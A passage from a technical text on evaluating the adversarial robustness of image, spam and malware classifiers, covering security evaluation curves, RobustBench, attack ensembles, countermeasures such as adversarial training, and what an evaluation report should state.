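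Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate for a new input shows that the label is stable, not that it is correct. A network that confidently classifies a malicious file as harmless can have a large certified radius around that file. Certified accuracy avoids this problem only because the evaluator knows the correct labels of the test inputs.

The verifier may be wrong, too. To catch tools that wrongly claim a proof, VNN-COMP includes problems with hidden adversarial examples that PGD is unlikely to find. One competitor, SobolBox, reports that a property holds when its search finds no violation, and its developer acknowledges that such results aren't proofs. Even a sound method may assume exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its numbers. An input extremely close to the decision boundary can then get one label in the proof and another when the network runs. In 2026 the VNN-COMP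 organisers began running every claimed counterexample on one fixed version of the software, so that they could at least reproduce their verdicts in such borderline cases.

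## Comparing classifiers and choosing one to deploy

After attacking several classifiers, and certifying them where possible, an evaluator usually has to recommend one. The choice is easy if one classifier's security evaluation curve lies above all the others. In the 2014 spam experiment, for example, one filter did best at every attack strength. When curves cross, the better classifier depends on how much the attacker can change.

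### Curves that cross

Suppose two image classifiers have these accuracies at four attack strengths:

| Attack strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 80% | 30% | 5% |
| Model B | 88% | 70% | 50% | 30% |

Classifier A is 10 points more accurate than B at attack strength 1 but 20 points less accurate at strength 2. If accuracy falls linearly between these strengths, the two are equally accurate at about 1.33. Two evaluators who measure correctly will therefore recommend different classifiers if one tests only at strength 1 and the other only at strength 2.

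The area under a curve combines all the strengths in one number. Adding up the average height of the curve over each interval gives

A: 87.5 + 55 + 17.5 = 160

B: 79 + 60 + 40 = 179

so B has the larger area. But this result depends on where the evaluator stops the curve. Up to strength 2, A has an area of 142.5 and B only 139.

Area is the wrong summary when the designer knows the attacker's real limit. If the attacker can't exceed strength 1, her best attack leaves A with 80% accuracy and B with 70%, so the designer should choose A, even though B does better at strengths 2 and 3.

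Even when the limit is uncertain, comparing classifiers by area treats every limit from 0 to 3 as equally likely, which the designer may not believe. Suppose she thinks the limit is either 1 or 2. If she chooses A, she gains 10 points if the limit is 1 and loses 20 if it is 2, so A is the better choice only if she thinks a limit of 1 is more than twice as likely as a limit of 2.

### RobustBench

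*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is the best-known public ranking of robust image classifiers, and it uses one attack strength for each norm. It aims to distinguish defences that work from those that only seem to. It tests each classifier with AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks, and also accepts lower accuracy figures that outsiders obtain with adaptive attacks. In general, a classifier can only enter if it has non-zero gradients, uses no randomness, and doesn't solve an optimisation problem for each input, because defences that break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder.

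Croce and colleagues argue that, with these restrictions, evaluators can mostly estimate robustness accurately without designing a new attack for each defence. The networks with dummy classes may be a counterexample. Their design doesn't obviously break any of the three rules, yet an adaptive attack reduced one network's accuracy to roughly half of what AutoAttack had measured.

The table gives the top entries in the model tables that come with RobustBench's software.

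| Data | Permitted change | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Paper published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 2024 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 2023 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 2023 |

The newest entries in these tables date from 2024. As of August 2025, the project's code had last changed on 31 March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. The online ranking includes a few more networks, and later papers may report better results, so these figures may not be the best known in 2026.

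Benchmark results show substantial progress on CIFAR-10. In late 2020, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* listed a best accuracy of 65.87% under attacks that change each pixel value by at most 8/255, compared with 44.04% for a well-known network from 2018. It also listed four published defences that classified about 89% to 94% of unaltered images correctly but less than 1.5% under attack.

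Small differences in such a ranking can be due to chance. RobustBench's instructions include a short trial on 50 images, in which one network has 52% accuracy against two of AutoAttack's four attacks. Against all four attacks on the whole test set, the same network has 59.53% accuracy. Adding attacks can't raise accuracy, so the difference comes from the choice of images. With 50 images, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. The top two ImageNet networks are only 0.12 points apart, or 6 images out of 5,000.

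An evaluator can reduce the sampling error in a comparison of two classifiers by testing both on the same inputs and counting the inputs that fool only one of them. Suppose that, of 1,000 images, 60 fool only classifier B and 40 fool only classifier A. A's accuracy on these images is 2 percentage points higher, with a standard error of about 1 point. If 210 images fool only B and 190 fool only A, the difference is still 2 points but the standard error is about 2, so the evidence that A is better is much weaker.

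### How close an attack comes to the best known

A ranking of classifiers also depends on how well the attacks worked. The AttackBench benchmark scores each attack by how close it comes to the best result from a pool of attacks. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) explains this method and builds on it.

AttackBench uses minimum-norm attacks and takes, for each image, the smallest change that any attack in the pool has found. The security evaluation curve drawn from these best distances is the attack frontier. An attack's optimality index is then

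(R − area under the attack's curve) / (R − area under the frontier).

Both areas stop at the strength where the frontier reaches zero accuracy. R is the area if no attack worked, which equals the accuracy without attack multiplied by that strength. An attack that matches the frontier everywhere scores 1.

Suppose a classifier labels four images correctly, and two attacks find these distances:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Best of the two |
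|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Image 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Image 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Image 4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Area up to 0.8 | 0.525 | 0.600 | 0.475 |
| Optimality index | 0.85 | 0.62 | 1 |

The frontier reaches zero at 0.8, so R is 0.8. Each area is the average of the distances above it, with 0.9 counted as 0.8. Attack 1 scores (0.8 − 0.525) / (0.8 − 0.475) = 0.85. Attack 2 is weaker overall but finds a smaller change than Attack 1 for two of the images, so an evaluator should run both.

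A high index doesn't show that an attack is close to the true minimum, because the frontier includes only the best results from the attacks tried. Adding a third attack that finds distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 lowers the index of attack 1 from 0.85 to 0.33, although neither attack 1 nor the classifier has changed.

### Attack ensembles with a query budget

*Adversarial Frontiers*, a July 2026 preprint, applies this index to combinations of attacks. Its authors include Biggio and Roli, and it comes from the group that developed the 2013 gradient attack and the 2014 evaluation framework. The group has a stake in the result because it has long recommended using whole curves rather than single attack strengths.

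Scionis and colleagues used seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN and a new minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD, although not every attack works in every norm. They also varied the attacks by adding random restarts and by targeting particular wrong labels. For each of the norms ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, they built an ensemble by repeatedly giving more queries to whichever attack raised the average index most per additional query, until they had used a budget of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. A query is one forward pass through the network to get its scores or one backward pass to get a gradient.

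They chose the ensembles on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images for each. The table shows how many of the 13 held-out defences the ensembles attacked at least as well as AutoAttack did. They did not compare the two in ℓ0, which AutoAttack doesn't cover.

| Norm | Whole curve, 4,000 queries | Whole curve, 12,000 queries | Usual single strength, 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
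| ℓ1 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 9 | 10 | 5 |

The strongest result is in ℓ2, where the largest ensemble, at the usual strength, left robust accuracy an average of 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack did. In ℓ∞, the norm that most work on image classifiers uses, AutoAttack was better by an average of 0.2 points at the usual strength.

Comparing whole curves favours the ensembles, because Scionis and colleagues chose them to maximise the same index they used for the comparison. AutoAttack tests only one strength per run, so they ran it at ten strengths and joined the results with straight lines, which may have distorted its curve. Comparing at the usual strength favours AutoAttack, because its designers built it for tests at a fixed strength.

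AutoAttack used at most 7,566 queries per image at the usual strength, and only about 200 for the weakest networks, because it stops attacking an image once it has fooled the network. It therefore often takes fewer queries than an ensemble when the evaluator cares about only one strength, but if she needs the whole curve, one run of an ensemble can replace many runs of AutoAttack.

### Rankings that change with attack strength

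Scionis and colleagues also used AutoAttack to rank 20 CIFAR-10 networks and 10 ImageNet networks at ten attack strengths. Under ℓ2 attacks, 17 of the CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places in the ranking as the strength varied. Under ℓ∞ attacks, every ImageNet network moved at least two places.

These shifts don't all matter equally to a designer. Some occur at very small strengths, where the ranking mostly reflects accuracy without attack, and others may involve differences of only a few images. In ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of networks whose curves crossed above the usual strength, so most ℓ∞ shifts probably occur at smaller strengths.

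Under ℓ2 attacks, networks C9 and C19 show a reversal similar to that of models A and B. C19 leads at the usual strength of 0.5, with 71.1% to C9's 58.9%, but C9 overtakes it at larger strengths.

Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index, which avoids the need to choose an attack strength. For each image, they take the largest distance any tested classifier achieved. These distances give a curve, called the defence frontier, for an imaginary classifier that is as robust on each image as the best tested classifier for that image. A classifier's index is the area under its curve divided by the area under the frontier.

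Suppose the smallest changes that fool classifier A on three images are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, and those that fool classifier B are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The defence frontier consists of the larger distance for each image: 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, which add up to 1.8. A's index is therefore 1.5/1.8 = 83%, and B's is 1.2/1.8 = 67%. But at an attack strength of 0.25, B classifies all three images correctly, while A classifies only two correctly.

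The index has this weakness because the area under a curve equals the average distance, a summary that Biggio and Roli had themselves criticised. For example, in the published ℓ∞ results, the network labelled C6 has the highest index, 87.7%, while C4 and C19 have about 84%. But at 8/255, AutoAttack leaves C6 with 66.5% accuracy and the other two with 67.8%. A designer who expects attacks of up to 8/255 has no reason to prefer C6. Scionis and colleagues also advise designers to consider where on the curve robustness matters most.

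C6 also ranks 13th to 16th of 20 in the other three norms. Another network, C8, ranks in the top three in ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 but 16th in ℓ∞. A designer who doesn't know which kind of change the attacker will make should therefore compare rankings in several norms rather than in ℓ∞ alone.

The index also depends on which classifiers are in the comparison, since adding one can raise the frontier. All the attacks in the pool use gradients, so the results can't be trusted for defences that mask gradients.

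Scionis and colleagues suggest using the smallest ensemble to reject weak candidates early. If a new classifier's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established classifier's curve after 12,000, more queries can't raise the new curve. Stopping there saves two thirds of the computation, but it doesn't prove that the new classifier is less robust, because both curves are upper bounds and a better attack might lower the established classifier's curve below the new one's.

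### Countermeasures for simple detectors

If none of the candidates is secure enough, the designer can try a countermeasure. This produces a new classifier, so the evaluator has to test it with attacks adapted to the change, at the same false positive rate as before. The designer can then see how much security the countermeasure adds and what drawbacks it has.

**Spreading weight evenly over the features.** If no single word has much influence on a spam filter's score, a spammer should have to change more words. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* gives a measure of evenness from earlier work:

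E = 2/(d − 1) × [d − (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_d)],

where d is the number of features and s_k is the share of the total absolute weight held by the k largest weights. E is 1 if all the weights have the same size and 0 if one feature has all the weight. For the four-word spam filter, with absolute weights of 2.0, 1.6, 1.5 and 1.2, E is 0.87.

The same study compared E with the average number of changes needed to evade each of 200 trained linear classifiers. The correlation was almost zero. One likely reason is that E doesn't depend on the messages. Suppose every weight in a filter has size 1 and a typical spam message scores 0.5, so one change is enough to evade it. Another filter has weights of size 3, 1, 1 and 1, and a typical spam message scores 3.5. This filter is less even but takes at least two changes to evade. The experiment shows that evenness is a poor way to choose between ordinary filters,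 but it doesn't rule out that training a filter to have more even weights could help.

In tests on Android malware, a realistic attack almost always evaded Sec-SVM, the version of DREBIN with more even weights. Even without an attack, Sec-SVM caught 23% fewer malicious apps than DREBIN.

**Choosing features with the attacker in mind.** Adversarial feature selection looks for the set of features that maximises

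G + λS,

where G is accuracy without attack, S is the average number of changes needed for evasion, and λ sets how much security counts. The method rescales S so that the best candidate at each step scores 1. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the designer is considering two words. Adding one word would give an accuracy of 0.96 and force spammers to make 3 changes, for a total of 0.96 + 0.5 × 3/4 = 1.335. Adding the other would give 0.95 and 4 changes, for a total of 0.95 + 0.5 = 1.45, so the method picks the word that makes the filter slightly less accurate and harder to evade.

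The spam experiment used the highest λ that lowered the detection rate by no more than 1% in the absence of attack. The resulting filters were harder to evade than ordinary ones, but a spammer who could change 20 words still evaded them almost every time.

Results on PDF malware were less clear. The researchers started from 114 keywords, removed them one at a time, and attacked an RBF SVM by adding up to 50 keywords to each file. The method did better in most cases against an attacker with perfect knowledge, but few of the differences were statistically significant. Against an attacker with a surrogate, it was significantly better for three of the four feature-set sizes once the attacker could add more than about 3 keywords.

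The method mostly kept keywords that are more common in malicious files. That is a good strategy against an attacker who can only add keywords, because she can't remove the ones that make her file look malicious. But Xu and colleagues later showed that attackers can delete parts of a PDF and keep the exploit working, so the measured gain may not hold against attackers who do this.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. Choosing 100 of 500 words one at a time means evaluating 45,050 sets of words. With five-fold cross-validation, that requires training more than 225,000 filters, even before tuning their settings. Ordinary feature selection of this kind requires training just as many, but the adversarial version also requires attacking each one. The designer only has to do this before deployment, unless she repeats the selection whenever she retrains the filter.

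A two-class detector assigns every possible input to one of its two classes, so it may label as legitimate an input that looks nothing like any legitimate sample. A one-class classifier learns what one class looks like and rejects everything else. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2015), in *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks*, combine both kinds so that the region labelled legitimate fits more closely around real legitimate samples.

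In the earlier two-vector example, the malicious vector is at (0, 0), the legitimate one is at (2, 2), and the attacker starts from (1, 0). She has to move 0.71 to cross the boundary midway between the vectors. If the detector only accepts inputs within 1 of the legitimate vector, she has to move 1.24. But the detector then also blocks a harmless input at (3.5, 2).

Biggio and colleagues report better security in spam and malware detection without a significant loss of accuracy when there is no attack. Some of the same researchers had expected in their 2013 study that a tighter boundary would cause more false positives. A designer should therefore measure the false positive rate on new legitimate data, including unusual inputs.

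**Rejecting unusual inputs.** An image classifier can refuse to label an input that doesn't resemble its training data or for which no class scores highly. This rule rejects many adversarial examples, but an attacker who knows it can search for one that it accepts. Pintor and colleagues tested two rejection defences, and a properly working attack reduced the robust accuracy of each to 3% or less.

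Rejection also has drawbacks when there is no attacker. Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 ordinary images correctly, and a new rule makes it reject 50 of the 1,000. If it would have mislabeled 20 of those, it now gets 920 right and 30 wrong and leaves 50 for a person to check. The evaluator should report all three numbers, because the error count alone would make a classifier that rejects everything look perfect. Whether a rejection is harmless depends on the application. It may be harmless when a bank can ask the customer for more proof of identity, but not when a moving car has to react before a person could check the image.

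### Adversarial training

For deep networks, the countermeasure with the strongest record is adversarial training. Its designer looks for the network weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: the average of max J(x + δ, y; θ), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

J is the network's loss on an image x with correct label y. In practice, the designer attacks each batch of training images with a method such as PGD, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. The attack on the next batch targets the updated network.

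Adversarial training takes a lot of computing time. With ten PGD steps, each update requires ten gradients for the attack and one for the weights, about eleven times as many as ordinary training. Faster versions exist, but the resulting classifiers can perform somewhat worse. In RobustBench's tables, an ImageNet network trained with one faster version has 55.62% accuracy without attack and 26.24% under attack. A network with the same architecture from a different adversarial training run has 64.02% and 34.96%.

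Adversarial training protects best against the kind of change used in training, as with the PDF detectors trained on files from a single attack. Scionis and colleagues tested two networks with the same architecture, both from the same earlier paper. The table gives their accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Norm used in training | ℓ1 attack, 12 | ℓ2 attack, 0.5 | ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.1% |
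| ℓ∞ | 5.3% | 65.7% | 57.6% |

If a designer chose the network trained against ℓ∞ attacks for its better result at 8/255, that network would have almost no protection against the ℓ1 attack, which can make large changes to a few pixels.

Adversarial training can make a network worse at handling changes that no attacker made. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on images with heavy simulated fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, compared with 22.0% to 38.8% for the three networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. But adversarial training does help on average across all the types of image damage in the collection the fog images came from.

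### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. One reason is that the most informative features may be easy for an attacker to change. Suppose an image has a strong feature, with a value of +1 or −1, that indicates the correct label 90% of the time, and a faint feature, with a value of +0.02 or −0.02, that indicates it 99% of the time. A classifier trained on ordinary images would rely on the faint feature and reach 99% accuracy. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.03 can always make the faint feature indicate the wrong label, which reduces this classifier's accuracy to 0%. The attacker can't reverse the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature has 90% accuracy with or without the attack.

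RobustBench's tables show how large the trade-off has been for networks with the same architecture. We calculated the last column, which gives the share of inputs attackers would have to alter before the adversarially trained network made fewer errors overall than the ordinary one.

| Data and architecture | Training | Without attack | Under attack | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | Ordinary | 94.78% | 0% | |
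| | Adversarial, 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | 7.9% |
| | Adversarial, 2023 | 92.44% | 67.31% | 3.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.52% | 0% | |
| | Adversarial, 2020 | 64.02% | 34.96% | 26% |

On ImageNet, the adversarially trained network loses 12.50 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images and gains 34.96 on attacked ones. The gain outweighs the loss when attackers alter more than 12.50 / (12.50 + 34.96) = 26% of the images. If an error on an attacked image does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the break-even share falls to about 3.5%. These shares are accurate only if every attacker stays within the stated bound and AutoAttack finds every adversarial example. If a better attack exists, the true shares are higher.

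The CIFAR-10 rows show that the trade-off isn't fixed. Between 2019 and 2023, designers kept the same architecture and raised accuracy both with and without an attack. They trained the 2023 network on extra images generated by a diffusion model, so part of the improvement came from more data. An ordinary network might also benefit from such data, in which case the table understates how much adversarial training still reduces accuracy without an attack.

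A designer can also choose a compromise between accuracy and robustness. One CIFAR-10 system in the tables combines an accurate network with a robust one and reaches 95.19% accuracy without attack and 69.71% under attack, compared with 93.68% and 73.71% for the top-ranked network. If all errors are equally serious, the combined system is the better choice unless attackers alter more than about 27% of the inputs, even though it ranks lower on RobustBench. A designer who needs a proof of robustness can include a certified network among the candidates, though this usually lowers accuracy further.

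### What an evaluation report should state

The people who choose a classifier may not have tested it themselves. The test report should give enough detail for them to judge whether the test matches the attackers they face, and for another evaluator to repeat it. The table shows a short report on a hypothetical spam filter that uses a neural network.

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Version 3.2, including the software that extracts words from emails. Threshold set to block 1% of legitimate mail |
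| Threat model | The spammer wants any message delivered. She knows the whole filter and can add or disguise up to 20 words, but the message must still advertise the product |
| Attacks and settings | Gradient-guided word changes from 10 starting points, and the same attack on a surrogate trained on 500 emails. Code and random seeds available |
| Curve | Spam caught after 0, 5, 10 and 20 changes: 96%, 81%, 52% and 9% |
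| Checks passed | The filter catches nothing when the limit is removed. More starting points make no difference. On 50 messages, trying every pair of changes finds nothing better. People read 40 altered messages, and all still advertise the product |
| Uncertainty | 2,000 spam messages, so ±2 points at 10 changes. Training on five different samples gives 48% to 55% at 10 changes |
| Cost | Catches 1 point less spam without attack than the current filter. Takes twice as long to train |
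| Not tested | Text inside images, and spammers who send test messages to the filter |

The threat model should come before the results, because it determines which part of the curve matters. The filter catches 81% of attacked spam if spammers can realistically change only 5 words, but 9% if they can change 20. The report should give the full curve for every candidate, measured with the same attacks, test messages and false positive rate.

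The report should describe the attack settings in as much detail as the results, because "PGD at 8/255" could mean 10 steps or 1,000, with a good step size or a useless one. For query attacks, it should also give the number of queries, and for any ensemble, the pool from which the evaluator chose it. Including results from outside tests next to the designer's own also helps. RobustBench has a field for each, and for one network from 2020 it lists 58% as the designers' figure and 53.42% under AutoAttack.

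The uncertainty entry should separate error due to chance from error due to a weak attack. The margin of ±2 points covers only the choice of test messages, and testing more messages would reduce it. The range from 48% to 55% shows how much the result depends on the training data, which matters if the owner plans to retrain the filter every week. If the attack failed to find the best changes, the filter is less secure than the curve suggests. Testing more messages would not reveal this, so the report has to list the evaluator's checks on the attack itself.
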